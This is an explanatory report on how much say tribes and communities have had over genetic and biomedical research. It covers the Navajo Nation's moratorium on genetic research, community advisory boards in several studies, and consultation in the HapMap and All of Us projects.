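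The answers about types of research are more useful for writing a policy. Of the 690 respondents, 548 would allow research on health and disease, but only 316 would allow research on migration. The moratorium applies equally to both. More than 80 percent also thought a future policy should include tribal oversight and protections for shared data. Many of those who wanted to lift the moratorium therefore wanted strict rules in its place.

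### Eight years of drafting

Serious work on those rules began at a workshop in Albuquerque in 2017. NIH's *Tribal Data Sharing and Genetics Policy Development Workshop* gives the dates as August 30 to September 1 and lists Beverly Becenti-Pigman, then chair of the Navajo review board, among the speakers. Denetclaw reported that the Navajo leaders, researchers and medicine men there were "pretty much in consensus" on allowing genetic research. The survey a year later found much more doubt. This is not surprising, because people who chose to attend a three-day genetics workshop were unlikely to have typical views.

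In February 2018 the Council's Naabik'íyáti' Committee set up a working group to write a genetics policy and related code amendments. The group held conferences, gave talks to healers and hospital staff, and produced the literature review. The pandemic halted its meetings until October 2021, and the survey results came out that December. By April 2024 the group was discussing a draft policy statement and amendments.

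The 2024 bill proposed to re-establish the group and adopt an official policy statement covering research on plants, animals and ecosystems as well as people. Under the policy, the Nation would own any resulting intellectual property and products, and would decide when to share data. This would go much further than the 2002 moratorium, which only barred genetic research within the Nation's jurisdiction.

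The bill gave the group fourteen voting members. Ten would come from the Council committee, the health department, the review board and the existing working group. The other four would be a medicine person and three community representatives. The first ten could start work at once and would help choose the other four. The bill asked for community representatives with extensive cultural or medical experience and some background in genetics.

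The working group went about seventeen months after the bill without its four community members, although its official mission is to write a policy "for and with" the Navajo Nation. The four seats were blank on the Navajo Nation Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2025) for September 26. In November the Navajo Nation Council (2025) advertised them and said applicants needed no expertise in genetics, which was more welcoming than the bill. The seats were still blank on the Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2026) for March 6, when members were due to review policy drafts. The April 9 agenda has names for all four, along with three members from the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board.

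The most recent record, the Navajo Nation Council's *Approved Agenda Regular Meeting* (2026) for May 18, lists a session on reviewing and planning the policy document with a lawyer from the Council's legislative office, and another meeting on June 1. The condition for ending the moratorium was therefore still unmet. Under the bill, the group's members serve until the next Council takes office, which should be in early 2027, and can stay for at most six months after that.

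Stopping research under this arrangement is much easier than restarting it. A committee could impose the moratorium by resolution, but ending it takes a complete policy, amendments to the code and a vote of the full Council. That bias may be sensible if the main danger is exploitation. It also means that delay has the same effect as refusal, without anyone having to defend a decision to refuse.

### Who approves research in the city?

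The moratorium covers the Nation's jurisdiction, but a large part of the Navajo population lives outside it. Claw and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2010 census that counted about 150,000 Navajo people on the Nation, 33,000 in towns along its border and 86,000 in metropolitan areas. Others leave the Nation for medical care. Begay and colleagues note that doctors often refer Navajo patients with rare diseases to specialists off the reservation, who may then enrol them in genetic studies. These are often the patients geneticists most want to study.

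On paper, the Nation's authority extends to Navajo people outside its territory. Its research code describes information about Navajo individuals as the inalienable intellectual property of the Navajo people, subject to the Nation's oversight. But a city hospital doesn't need a permit from the Nation's research board, so the board has none to cancel. Normally the hospital's IRB approves the study and the patient signs a consent form, without anyone having to ask the tribe.

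*A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Beans, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion of who ought to approve such studies. Thirty-six people with experience in fields such as bioethics, law and genetics attended at least one of three online sessions in March and April 2021, so the opinions are five years older than the paper. The organisers mostly invited members of their own research consortium, federal employees and other specialists. The participants were experts, many of them Indigenous, and their opinions cannot be taken to represent the views of Native Americans living in cities.

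The attendees agreed that tribes should have a role but did not settle on a procedure. They based that role on solidarity, the idea that a tribe owes its members care wherever they live. Solidarity explains why a tribe would want to review a study in Phoenix, but not why a hospital there would have to heed the tribe's review. One attendee said, "You cannot just go off the reservation and take people's samples," but at present a researcher usually can do so with an IRB's approval and the donor's consent.

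Attendees' suggestions would give tribes very different amounts of power. The mildest was that tribal councils take a position on a study and tell their urban members, who would then decide for themselves. Another was that written agreements, grounded in treaty rights, let urban Indian organisations or community advisory boards review research. Attendees also suggested that universities list the tribes with which they have agreements, and require a community engagement plan from any investigator who wants to work with a tribe not on the list.

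The strongest suggestion was for the National Institutes of Health to intervene when researchers it funds collect data without tribal approval. Researchers would take this seriously because the agency controls their money, and the approach would work the same way in a city as on a reservation. It is hard to decide whose approval they need, though, because patients at one urban clinic may belong to dozens of tribes, some of which have no one to review a genetics protocol. The consultation policy at Arizona's public universities partly resolves this by focusing, for research off tribal land, on the specific tribe that the results may affect. Beans and colleagues do not describe a case in which any of these mechanisms stopped or changed a study.

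### Willing individuals and a collective refusal

In the 1990s, researchers found an inherited mutation behind the colon cancers in one large Navajo family. Suppose a woman on the Navajo Nation has a family history of colon cancer and wants to join a study of its genetic causes. She is an adult and understands the risks, but the moratorium, which she may never have heard of, prevents her from taking part at home. If the study would have led to a better test or treatment, her relatives lose that too.

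Some Navajo people have made a version of this argument. Janene Yazzie, a community organiser who took part in the birth cohort study, told the 2017 workshop that she supported lifting the ban but had "a lot of concerns". She also complained that communities near contaminated land have to prove for themselves that mining made them ill. A ban on genetic research removes one way to do that. Researchers close to the policy have also acknowledged this drawback. One fellowship applicant wrote in an abstract that the moratorium limits the Nation's opportunities to benefit from genetic research. Grantome lists that abstract with publications by Nanibaa' Garrison, now the working group's vice-chair.

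The best reply is that the woman's DNA isn't only hers. Attendees at the 2021 workshop argued that a few participants can compromise information about a whole group. This happened to the Navajo when researchers published detailed family trees from Ramah, a small Navajo community in New Mexico, covering 1,105 people over seven generations, and used them to calculate inbreeding. They concluded that the community was not highly inbred, but Begay and colleagues still worry about stereotypes and residents' privacy. One person cannot accept those risks on behalf of everyone else in the family tree. This is a good reason to control what researchers publish and whether they name the community, but a weaker reason to ban a study that would neither publish such details nor name the community.

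A second reply is that she isn't giving up much. Beans and colleagues write that genomics has so far mostly failed to produce measurable benefits for Native American communities. That may be fair in general, but SCID screening, which came from research on Navajo families, is a large exception. The reply is also partly circular, because a population that stays out of genetic research is less likely to benefit from it. The moratorium has not stopped discovery altogether. Researchers identified the genes behind two serious childhood diseases in Navajo patients in 2006 and 2008, though at least the first discovery relied on samples from earlier studies, and such samples eventually run out.

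She could also join a study in Albuquerque, so the moratorium restricts her less, but it also protects her less. Only people who can travel, or whose doctors refer them elsewhere, have this choice. Those who join studies elsewhere give their samples to institutions that the Navajo board does not supervise, so the people most willing to take part in genetic research get the least protection from their own government.

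The Navajo Nation is a government, and governments often forbid things that some citizens would agree to. One workshop attendee said that Americans seem comfortable with corporations having collective rights but uncomfortable with tribes having them. I think that is a fair complaint, and anyone who accepts that a state may regulate medical research should accept that a tribe may too. But citizens can't object to a rule they don't know about, and the survey suggests that most didn't know about this one.

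A pause made sense in 2002, when the Nation had no rules for genetic research and no quick way to write them. The case for continuing it weakens the longer the rules take. The survey suggests a compromise in which the Nation would allow studies of serious inherited disease but keep its ban on migration research and on reusing samples without permission. The review board could supervise the permitted studies by requiring quarterly reports and votes on publication, as it already does for vaccine trials.

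## What have community advisory boards changed in biomedical studies?

Most communities have no government that can refuse a research permit. Researchers usually offer them a community advisory board (CAB), whose advice the researchers can ignore. *Researchers' experiences working with community advisory boards* (Brockman, Balls-Berry and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 89 percent of 48 federally funded US research centres had a CAB. In the published record, boards change consent forms and recruitment fairly often, study designs less often, and the decision to run a study hardly ever.

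### From AIDS activism to a funding condition

Community advisory boards began in HIV research. According to *Community engagement group model in basic and biomedical research*, the idea that patients should have a part in that research first took shape in the Denver Principles of 1983. In the late 1980s, activists formed coalitions to get a say in the AIDS studies in their communities. *Challenges of establishing a Community Advisory Board (CAB)* describes these coalitions as the first advisory boards and credits them with changing how the United States approves drugs. None of the later boards described below had as large an effect.

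Funders then made boards compulsory. Zhao, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Forming and implementing community advisory boards in low- and middle-income countries*, date the requirement to 1987, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) mandated boards for HIV trials. Safo, Cunningham and colleagues (2016), in *A place at the table*, date it to 1990, when the NIH's institute for infectious diseases required boards for everything it funded. These are probably two separate rules. They changed who was in charge. Activists had formed the first groups to put pressure on researchers, but now researchers had to set up their own groups to get grants.

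### How a board works

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 83 publications describing 88 boards in poorer countries, most of which worked on HIV. Only 24 of the publications explained how a board got its members. Researchers, community members or both usually chose people deliberately, for instance to balance age, sex and religion, and few boards held elections. New members often got a few days' training in medicine and research ethics, and boards met from weekly to yearly. Most of the money came from abroad. Of the 34 boards whose funders the reviewers could identify, 14 belonged to projects that the NIH funded entirely, and only one, in South Africa, had only domestic funding.

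A board's view of a study depends on what researchers bring to it. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has three standing boards of 17 to 25 members. As Brockman and colleagues describe it, the researcher sends a summary of the project, any material for review, such as a recruitment flyer, and a list of questions. The researcher then talks for 10 to 15 minutes at the meeting, and the members discuss the project for another 15 to 20. A coordinator sends written comments about three weeks later. A Mayo board may see a study only once, and the researcher decides what to ask, whereas the Navajo board follows each study through to publication.

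### Consent forms, messages and recruitment

The clearest changes boards have made are to wording. *Exploring researchers' experiences of working with a researcher-driven, population-specific community advisory board* (Campbell, Susser and colleagues, 2015) describes a board for a study of schizophrenia genetics among Xhosa people in South Africa. The study aimed to enrol 1,100 people with schizophrenia and 1,100 without. The board had ten community members and seven members of the research team, which set the agenda. It met four times between July 2013 and August 2014, usually for 60 to 90 minutes, so all its advice came from four to six hours of discussion.

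One hard question was what to call the illness. A project manager had suggested a Xhosa phrase meaning "emotional or thought problems", which some members found too broad. Another option meant "losing your mind". The group chose the English word "schizophrenia" as the clearest and least offensive, and left fieldworkers to explain it in person. Members also asked for a separate consent form for HIV testing and pointed out mistakes in the Xhosa translation. These changes were small, but the team was about to use the name with more than two thousand people, many of whom had the illness.

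The board suggested recruiting through hospital nurses who already knew the area, and taking several contact details for each participant in case people moved. But Campbell and colleagues admit that it did not resolve a problem with payment. The study paid R150 for a day's participation, about a twelfth of an average month's income for a black South African, and within weeks it had more volunteers for the comparison group than fieldworkers could handle. Some board members suggested recruiting at churches and community centres instead. Others wanted nurses to refer people, which the researchers thought could lead to favouritism and a biased sample.

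The paper also acknowledges that the team could have got many of the board's suggestions from published research or from Xhosa clinicians. The account is based on minutes and researchers' notes, and seven of its ten authors represented the research team on the board, so it would help to know what the community members thought.

Between 2019 and 2022, members of a board of Bangkok residents ranked malaria messages by importance, tested survey questions about COVID-19, and commented on recruitment messages for a drug trial (Osterrieder, Ruangkajorn and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of the Bangkok Health Research and Ethics Interest Group*). A board at the Mayo Clinic advised a researcher to replace "obesity" with "healthy weight" because "obesity" could stigmatise people.

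### Study design and the research question

The Mayo Clinic study has the best numbers on how often a board influences larger parts of a study. Brockman and colleagues invited all 34 researchers who had presented to a board between 2014 and 2017. Only 17 took part, though the abstract gives the impression that all 34 did. Seven of the 17 said the board had influenced their study's design, and seven said it had influenced how they carried out the study. Four said it had influenced their initial ideas, and one said it had influenced the analysis. On average, researchers named 1.8 of seven possible areas of influence.

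That average could be too low, since some researchers may have asked only about recruitment, and several people had forgotten the details by the time of the interviews, about four years after the meetings. But it could just as easily be too high, because researchers who ignored three emails about the boards probably got less out of them. The score also gives a changed word the same weight as a changed protocol. Praise from researchers is weak evidence that a board changed anything, since all 17 called the advice valuable, including at least one who could not name any area it had influenced.

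The largest design changes were in Ugandan trials of penicillin for children with early rheumatic heart disease, which can follow untreated throat infections. *Community-informed trial design and implementation to optimize recruitment and retention* (Alepere, Akullo and colleagues, 2026) describes these trials. While writing the protocol for the first trial, the team held four consultations, each with four to nine parents, teachers and community leaders. Those consulted wanted families to discuss the trial together before anyone signed, have regular contact with a staff member they trusted, and be offered weekend appointments.

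The team built the trial around these requests. Groups of seven or eight families watched a video, heard a nurse explain the disease, and asked questions together. Staff then checked in private that each family had understood, and only then asked for consent. The process took about 90 minutes. Children assigned penicillin got their monthly injections at Saturday gatherings with games and health lessons, and each family had a case manager to call.

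More than 97 percent of the children stayed in the trial for its two years, and nurses gave 10,284 of the 10,374 scheduled injections. In other poor countries, adherence to preventive treatment for this disease has been as low as 27 percent. Alepere and colleagues, who come from the trial team, attribute the trial's high retention and adherence largely to community input. But they had no comparison group, and phone calls, home visits and travel money would probably have kept families in the trial no matter who suggested them. They also give the consent rate as above 99 percent in one passage of the paper and above 95 percent in another. The changes to the trial's design are better documented than their effects, and they go well beyond wording.

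Most of those changes came from the early consultations, which took place while the protocol could still be changed. The trials' advisory board changed less because the trials it worked on were already running. It got the team to expand its radio programmes, refine the messages sent home to parents, and add clinical demonstrations for caregivers at enrolment. In this programme, at least, timing seems to have mattered more than having a permanent body.

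Boards rarely choose the research question. One Mayo researcher responded to a board's comments by surveying patients about their access to health care, then used the results in a grant application. A community representative had a more direct say at the Melbourne Genomics Health Alliance, a group of hospitals and research bodies that introduced genomic testing into public hospitals in Victoria, Australia. *Making community voices heard in a research–health service alliance* (Wale, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2021) describes the work from the perspective of the alliance's advisory group. Outside reviewers drew up a shortlist of clinical projects, and a committee that included one member of the group made the final selection. The group had little influence over the projects after they started.

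### Data access and the decision to go ahead

The schizophrenia board also advised on data sharing. The university's ethics committee had asked whether patients would understand what it meant to let other scientists reuse their DNA. Board members replied that people with schizophrenia could decide this for themselves, and some thought that denying them a choice that other patients had would be stigmatising. Zhao and colleagues later credited the board with helping individual participants decide whether to share their data, but Campbell and colleagues report only that the board advised giving participants the choice.

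The advice was reasonable and also convenient for the researchers, because stricter advice would have limited what anyone could do with the samples. The schizophrenia board supported individual consent and, unlike many tribes, did not gain a say over later requests.

Some boards believe they can stop a study. Lwin, Cheah and colleagues (2014), in *Motivations and perceptions of community advisory boards*, interviewed the members of a board on the Thai-Myanmar border that advises a malaria research unit, which also runs free clinics for migrants and refugees. Members counted approving or rejecting research among their tasks. Their approval has some formal standing, since a later study from the same unit, *Optimal gestational weight gain and pregnancy outcomes, by BMI and height*, lists it alongside approval from an Oxford ethics committee. But the board had considered 28 studies by the time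 of the interviews, and Lwin and colleagues report no rejections.

Lwin and colleagues describe only one of the board's discussions in detail. Researchers wanted to test doses of primaquine, a malaria drug that can destroy red blood cells in people with a common inherited condition, and planned to have local blood donors on standby in case a participant needed a transfusion. Board members decided that the likely benefit to local people outweighed this small risk, then argued at length over whether the study should pay the donors, who were not participants. An ordinary ethics committee could easily have missed that question. Lwin and colleagues hoped the board would go on to write a general policy on payments, but they do not say what the donors received.

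As with tribal review, a study that researchers drop after a bad meeting would leave no publication. The best-known stoppages, however, were not the result of a board's advice. *Community engagement group model in basic and biomedical research* reports that trial sites in Cambodia and Cameroon for a drug to prevent HIV closed in 2004 after researchers failed to engage the affected communities. The United Nations AIDS programme, the World Health Organization and the advocacy group AVAC then wrote guidelines on involving communities in such trials.

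### What "token" members say

In late 2012, Safo and colleagues interviewed 14 of the 17 members of an advisory board at an HIV research centre in the Bronx, New York. All 14 worked for local organisations, and 11 were current or former directors. One had sometimes "felt like a token". Another described meetings where researchers set the agenda and members "nod and agree". This member saw a choice between becoming a professional rubber stamp and raising objections that might stop them being invited back.

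Members' complaints were often practical. One organisation waited more than a year for the academic centre to pass on grant money for its staff. A researcher gave participants gift cards for a shop two hours away by public transport. Members also said that researchers arrived with a study already designed, asked for access to an organisation's clients, and never came back with the results.

Safo and colleagues think that many of these mistakes were unintentional. That is probably true of the gift cards, but a board that sees plans early should catch this kind of error. Misunderstanding also cannot explain why researchers control the agenda. The members drew on their experience of several boards, so their comments are not only about the one in the Bronx. Because researchers at the same medical centre conducted the interviews, members had a reason to soften their criticism, and the criticism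 they did give deserves more weight than praise would.

For *Community Engagement and Collaboration between Researchers and Community Stakeholders*, Mthembu and Chimbari (2024) interviewed people involved in malaria and bilharzia research in Ingwavuma, a poor rural area of South Africa. Much of what the interviewees said about the local board's work sounds like public relations. One member said residents would accept or reject the researchers depending on how the board presented them. A headman said the board assured people the projects would not harm them, and added, "We always remind them to cooperate". Such work is not unusual for advisory boards. *Engaging with Community Advisory Boards (CABs) in Lusaka Zambia* lists finding potential participants and helping to trace missing ones among the tasks boards can perform.

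A board can serve the community by winning acceptance for a study if the study is safe and the rumours about it are false. But a board that has promised residents they will come to no harm has a reason not to look for harm, which makes it hard for the board to scrutinise the study independently. The Ingwavuma board also had a protective role. One member said that people from earlier projects had made local girls pregnant, and that the board should investigate such behaviour and report it to the headmen.

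The headmen had more leverage than the board because the project needed their permission. One headman found researchers working in a river and asked who had allowed it. The wider area's tribal council had approved the work, but the researchers had not told him. He said they had to consult the local leadership first, and the team then arranged meetings with all the tribal councils. The project also needed the labour of its local research assistants, who complained about their stipend and got it raised from R150 to R170. Mthembu and Chimbari say that the board played an integral part in decisions, but they do not describe a case in which it made the researchers change their plans.

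### Who speaks for the community?

A board's advice is only as representative as its members, and researchers often help choose them. Researchers also write most of the accounts of how well the boards work.

| Board | How it got its members | Who wrote the account |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia study, South Africa | Newspaper advert; invitations to clinicians, hospital boards and advocacy groups | Mostly the research team |
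| Melbourne Genomics | Interviews with the programme's director and the group's first chair | Group members and alliance staff |
| Heart disease trials, Uganda | Local consultation | The trial team |
| Thai-Myanmar border | Local committees sent some; most chose to join | Research unit staff and colleagues |
| Bangkok | Job advert and word of mouth | The group's facilitators and colleagues |
| HIV centre, the Bronx | Invitations from researchers who knew their organisations | Researchers at the same medical centre |
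| Ingwavuma, South Africa | Community meetings; a headman appointed some | The project's leader and a doctoral student |

Researchers tend to choose people who are easy to work with. Everyone on the schizophrenia board had at least a secondary education. Only two of its ten community members had schizophrenia, and both were active in patient groups. The Bangkok board required fluent English, although its facilitators later switched the meetings to Thai because some members struggled to contribute. Members like these can read a protocol and comment on it usefully, but they are less likely to know how a study looks to someone who has never heard of a clinical trial.

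Melbourne Genomics recruited people to its community advisory group who would "work constructively together". Wale and colleagues list "No dissenting voice present" among the group's limitations, along with a lack of men, young people, rural residents and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander members. The group could not supply the contacts staff needed for a project on data sharing with diverse communities, so staff interviewed the programme's own genetic counsellors instead.

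Even a well-chosen board member may not be in touch with the people they represent. On the Thai-Myanmar border, several members had told almost nobody that they were on the board, one of them because she was not allowed to cross the border to attend. In Uganda, the consultations that shaped the first heart trial took place in the capital, Kampala, while the trials ran in the northern districts of Gulu and Lira. The trial team says it recruited a broad mix of people, but families in the north would have known more about the roads, schools and clinics there.

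Payment affects who can serve. Members of the schizophrenia board were unpaid. The border board pays 500 baht a meeting, or about $17, and the Bangkok board pays twice that. In Melbourne, modest payments began only in mid-2015, and six members logged 250 hours of work in the group's first two years. Unpaid boards favour people who can afford to work for free. Moodley and Beyer, writing about South African biobanks, worry instead that payment could attract unemployed people who see a board as a source of income. Members of their own board asked for professional actors' fees when they appeared in an educational video. People who do extra work for a project can reasonably expect extra pay, though Moodley and Beyer present the request as a problem.

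Dependence is more serious when board members need the researchers for something other than money. The border unit provides health care to people who have few alternatives. One board member there said that the staff now treated him with more respect, and that otherwise he would be "just another patient". That would make it harder for him to vote against the unit's next study.

The most obvious remedy is to elect board members, but these can be elections in name only. Zhao and colleagues describe a South African vaccine site where an improvised meeting elected one person to represent 50 families. Another remedy is to keep researchers off the board. In 2012, an Alaskan institutional review board told the team behind a study of chemicals in breast milk to form a board in each community, and barred team members from joining. *Environmental health and justice and the right to research* describes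 this as part of a dispute that had already lasted five years, so the safeguard added to a long delay.

Patients can also run the board themselves. *How Patients Can Contribute to the Assessments of Health Technologies* describes boards of 10 to 20 patients and carers that began in the 1990s as an alternative to the drug industry's own panels. Patient organisations appoint the members, who run the boards and advise companies on matters such as trial design and pricing. This prevents researchers from picking their own advisers, but companies don't have to follow the advice. The approach works best where patients already have organisations able to appoint members.

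Some communities reject the idea that one person can speak for them. Researchers planning a trial in rural Guatemala, on reducing women's exposure to smoke from burning plastic, invited 12 to 15 people to form a board but could not establish one. *A village-level cluster randomized controlled implementation trial* gives several reasons. Government employees lacked authorisation, elected leaders could not commit to five years, and one person asked for a truck for their organisation. The leaders of the Xinca, an Indigenous people, made decisions collectively and did not want a single representative. *Evaluating community engagement in global health research* notes that some projects now use community assemblies alongside boards. An assembly would suit the Xinca better, and researchers would find it harder to fill with people they already know.

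## How much say did communities get in large genome projects?

Advisory boards for single studies usually start work after researchers have chosen the research question. In genome projects that sample many populations, governments may also have committed money and researchers may have enrolled thousands of people before anyone consults the communities concerned.

In three large genome projects, how much influence communities had depended heavily on when they became involved. Indigenous organisations opposed the Human Genome Diversity Project in the 1990s, before it had its main funding, and its planned worldwide collection of DNA samples never took place. The International HapMap Project consulted communities before taking their blood but after deciding to build the map, and they influenced how the samples were labelled and the conditions for using them. The US All of Us programme began formal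 consultation with tribes after its national launch. Tribes won limits on recruitment and a long delay in the release of data, but not the right to approve research on their members.

### The Human Genome Diversity Project

In 1991 a group of geneticists including Luca Cavalli-Sforza of Stanford University proposed collecting DNA from several hundred populations around the world. They wanted to study human origins and migration, and they gave priority to isolated peoples, who they thought might soon die out or merge with their neighbours. They took the idea to other scientists and funding agencies before taking it to the peoples they hoped to sample.

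Opponents called the Human Genome Diversity Project the "Vampire Project". In June 1993 Indigenous delegates in New Zealand issued the Mataatua Declaration, which demanded a halt until Indigenous peoples had discussed, understood and approved the project's implications. Some critics asked why scientists would spend money preserving the cells of endangered peoples instead of helping them survive. Others feared patents, especially after the US government patented a cell line from a Hagahai man in Papua New Guinea in 1995. The patent came from separate research, and the government later gave it up.

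The project's North American organisers responded with a model protocol that required a group's consent as well as the individual's. This was a big concession, but by then many Indigenous organisations opposed the project itself. In 1997 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the project had not settled on a plan precise enough to evaluate, and it never received large-scale funding.

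Indigenous opposition probably helped to stop the worldwide collection, though it is hard to say how much. Some anthropologists also disliked the project, and the proposal was vague, so it might have failed anyway. Still, this is the only one of the three projects where communities plausibly affected whether it went ahead, and they had no formal role in it.

Communities had less say over blood samples that laboratories already held. In 2002 researchers assembled a panel named after the Human Genome Diversity Project, with 1,064 cell lines from about 50 populations. Most of the lines came from existing collections, and they include samples from the Karitiana and Surui peoples of Brazil.

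The organisers of HapMap later blamed much of the controversy on misunderstandings that more community involvement would have prevented. That explanation fits the dispute over the Hagahai patent, but not the objection to research on origins, because someone can understand a migration study and still not want their people in it.

### HapMap's consultations

The International HapMap Project, launched in 2002, catalogued common patterns of human genetic variation. Neighbouring variants on a chromosome tend to pass from parent to child together, in a block called a haplotype. A researcher who knows the blocks can scan a genome with about 500,000 markers instead of checking all ten million common variants. The project's budget was about $120 million.

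Planning began in 2001 at a meeting of geneticists, ethicists, funders and some community members. Several people raised concerns about the social implications, but the attendees recommended going ahead. A planning group of geneticists and ethicists then decided which parts of the world to sample and whether to publish the populations' names. After that, researchers approached a Yoruba community in Ibadan, Nigeria, a university's residential community in Beijing, and several communities in Tokyo. The fourth set of samples came from Utah families who had given blood in 1980, and researchers asked the surviving donors to consent again.

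*Ethical and Community Issues Raised by the International HapMap Project* (2011), from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, explains that researchers at the new sites consulted communities before seeking individual consent. They used interviews, focus groups and public meetings, but were often short of time. In Nigeria, ethics approvals took more than six months, which left less time for consultation before the blood collection. The SARS epidemic compressed the work in Beijing, and a funder's impatience shortened it in Japan.

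But the project also waited for the communities. The laboratories that analysed the DNA did not have all the samples until more than a year and a half after the launch, which raised their costs and forced them to change their scientific plan.

Communities had the clearest influence over how the project described their samples. Each had input into the wording of its label, but only after the organisers had decided to identify every population. They did this because researchers would need to know which markers worked best in which group. They also thought anyone could guess the populations from the grants and institutions involved, so leaving the names out would give donors a false sense of security. The labels are narrow, such as "Yoruba in Ibadan, Nigeria", to discourage people from treating 90 Nigerians as representative of Africa.

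American Indians had a larger effect by staying out, which changed whom the project studied. In 2003 NHGRI met several leaders in American Indian health research. Most did not want tribes to take part, because the map would make it easier to study population history and compare populations. They suggested reconsidering once the medical benefits were clearer. The project went ahead without tribal samples.

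### The right to withdraw samples

HapMap set up a community advisory group at each place where it collected new samples. These groups were meant to watch over later research, which few boards attached to a single study do. The Coriell Institute for Medical Research, a non-profit repository in New Jersey, holds the samples. According to NHGRI, Coriell sends each community a quarterly report listing the researchers who received samples, their research topics, and the resulting papers. With reports like these, the Havasupai might have learned about the schizophrenia research within months.

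Coriell also agreed to refuse requests that went beyond the donors' consent, and to consult the advisory group if a proposed use raised questions. Very few requests would clearly go beyond that consent, because donors had agreed to many kinds of future genetic research, including studies of the history of human groups. Coriell offered each group up to $1,000 a year for expenses, which would pay for some meetings but not for independent scientific advice.

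The advisory groups' strongest power is to have their community's samples withdrawn. A written Coriell policy allows this if a substantial portion of the community wants it and the group has considered the matter carefully. Individual donors cannot withdraw their samples because Coriell does not know which sample is whose. Research ethics usually gives the right to withdraw to individuals rather than communities.

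If a community withdrew, Coriell would stop sending out its samples, but the genetic data could not be recalled because researchers around the world have already downloaded it. The policy does not specify what counts as a substantial portion of a community. The organisers thought a withdrawal was unlikely, and NHGRI's 2011 account does not report one. The groups could formally change the terms of future research and partly undo the collection, but there is no recorded case of either.

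### Did anyone ask whether HapMap should exist?

Critics, including the sociologist Jenny Reardon, objected that HapMap's organisers asked communities how to take part but never whether the project should exist. By the time researchers held a focus group in Ibadan, the funders had already accepted that a map of human variation was worth building and that it should compare named populations. A participant could say the money should go to clinics, but the consultation included no process for acting on that view.

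The organisers replied that they had never promised a community veto. They distinguished community engagement, which gives people a chance to express their views and influence how researchers collect and describe samples, from community consent, which lets a community refuse. They pointed out that ethicists had helped design the project from the start, and said they would not have collected samples anywhere they met significant opposition.

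This is a good answer to the charge that researchers ignored communities, but communities still had no say in whether the project existed. They had little leverage over the project as a whole because researchers could easily replace any one of them. The map could have used almost any population in Africa or Asia. If the people of Ibadan had refused, researchers could have gone to another city, and the results might still have affected Yoruba people who didn't want to be involved.

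But the organisers had no obvious body to ask. The residents of one university compound could not decide for more than a billion Han Chinese whether scientists should study their genetic variation. American tribes do have governments that can speak for their citizens, which makes the next case harder to excuse.

### All of Us starts before tribes are consulted

The NIH programme All of Us aims to collect health records, survey answers and DNA from at least a million people in the United States. Congress authorised and funded it through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The decision to create the programme was therefore made before it set up a tribal working group.

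The director, Eric Dishman, gave that group its task in October 2017. Its 16 members included tribal leaders, researchers and programme staff. They received the existing protocol and consent form, and Dishman asked them how to enable Native people to take part and what changes might help. The programme promised not to actively recruit tribal participants until it had reviewed the group's advice.

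The Tribal Collaboration Working Group published *Considerations for Meaningful Collaboration with Tribal Populations* in April 2018. The group offered options, some of them contradictory, without trying to reach a consensus, and warned that its work did not replace consultation with tribal governments. All of Us launched nationally later that year (Pharmacy Times, 2026), but formal consultation did not begin until May 24, 2019. NIH opened it because tribes had asked, according to the National Indian Health Board's *Resolution to Call upon the National Institutes of Health to Consult* (2020).

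Tribal leaders raised many concerns about NIH's All of Us program. In *Indigenous People Grill NIH on All of Us Protections*, Evans describes a June 2019 webinar at which Native people questioned Dishman. The National Indian Health Board, which represents tribes on health policy, complained in its *Comments on Tribal Engagement with the NIH All of Us Research Program* (2019) that NIH confused consultations with informal listening sessions, gave no clear deadlines, and sometimes tried to discuss three policies at one meeting. By then NIH had agreed to withhold Native participants' data from researchers during the consultation, but the board wrote that NIH had done so "only upon vigorous Tribal outcry".

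In November 2019 the United South and Eastern Tribes Sovereignty Protection Fund (USET SPF), then an organisation of 30 tribes, passed a resolution accusing some of the programme's sub-grantees of still recruiting tribal citizens. The resolution, *Request the National Institutes of Health to Engage in Meaningful Consultation*, called this a direct violation of NIH's commitments but did not name the sub-grantees. The two sides may have understood the commitment differently, since the programme's promise in the working group's report was temporary and its later promise covers only tribal land.

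### The data hold

When All of Us opened its research database in May 2020, it left out everyone who had identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. The same month, NIH asked tribes whether it should include these participants' stored samples in a study of COVID-19 antibodies. The All of Us Research Program's *Post-Consultation Decision* records that tribal leaders were generally positive about the study but thought including Native samples would do more harm than good. They worried about stigma from results based on a small number of people. NIH kept the samples out. The study plan had already provisionally excluded them, so the consultation mostly confirmed an existing decision.

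In March 2021, NIH published its main consultation report, which committed the All of Us Research Program not to recruit on tribal land without the tribe's permission, and not to reveal participants' tribal affiliation to researchers without the tribe's agreement. Current Native participants then had about six months to withdraw before researchers could see their data. The programme told them they did not have to do anything if they wanted to stay.

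The All of Us Research Program planned to start sharing the data after September 30, 2021, but did not. Its *2023 Tribal Consultation Report* explains that in 2022 two tribal advisory committees, one at NIH and one at its parent department, urged the programme to keep withholding the data until it had a review process that answered their concerns. Neither committee could order this, but the programme agreed. This is the best evidence in this case that advice changed a decision.

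The next consultation, in September 2023, was a poor substitute for negotiation between governments. Tribal leaders had registered, but no elected leader attended the online meeting. Only two letters arrived during the comment period, one from a tribe and one from an inter-tribal organisation. Leaders may have been busy, or tired of repeating themselves. USET SPF (2023) told NIH that its new questions were inappropriate when it had not dealt with the answers to the old ones.

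Tribes and their advisers kept the data out of the All of Us Research Program's database for almost five years, until the programme released it in February 2025. The programme's *All of Us Adds Data from 50% More Participants* (2025) cites three consultations, new training for researchers and more Indigenous members on the programme's governing bodies.

### What tribes asked for and what they got

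| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No recruitment on tribal land without permission | Granted |
| No release of tribal affiliation without the tribe's approval | Granted |
| No research use of the data until tribes develop and approve the oversight rules | Delayed, then released under the programme's own rules |
| Tribal consent before collecting data from members, wherever they live | Not adopted |
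| Current Native participants must actively choose to stay | Refused; they could withdraw |
| An independent Native task force to review research proposals | Not adopted; the existing review board can call in Native advisers |
| Local control and storage of data and samples | Possible only through future partnerships |

The recruitment rule is a real concession, but it restricts only what the programme does on reservations. The programme can still collect DNA from Native people who live outside tribal lands, and the working group reported that more than three-quarters do. People who live on tribal land can also join online or at an enrolment centre elsewhere.

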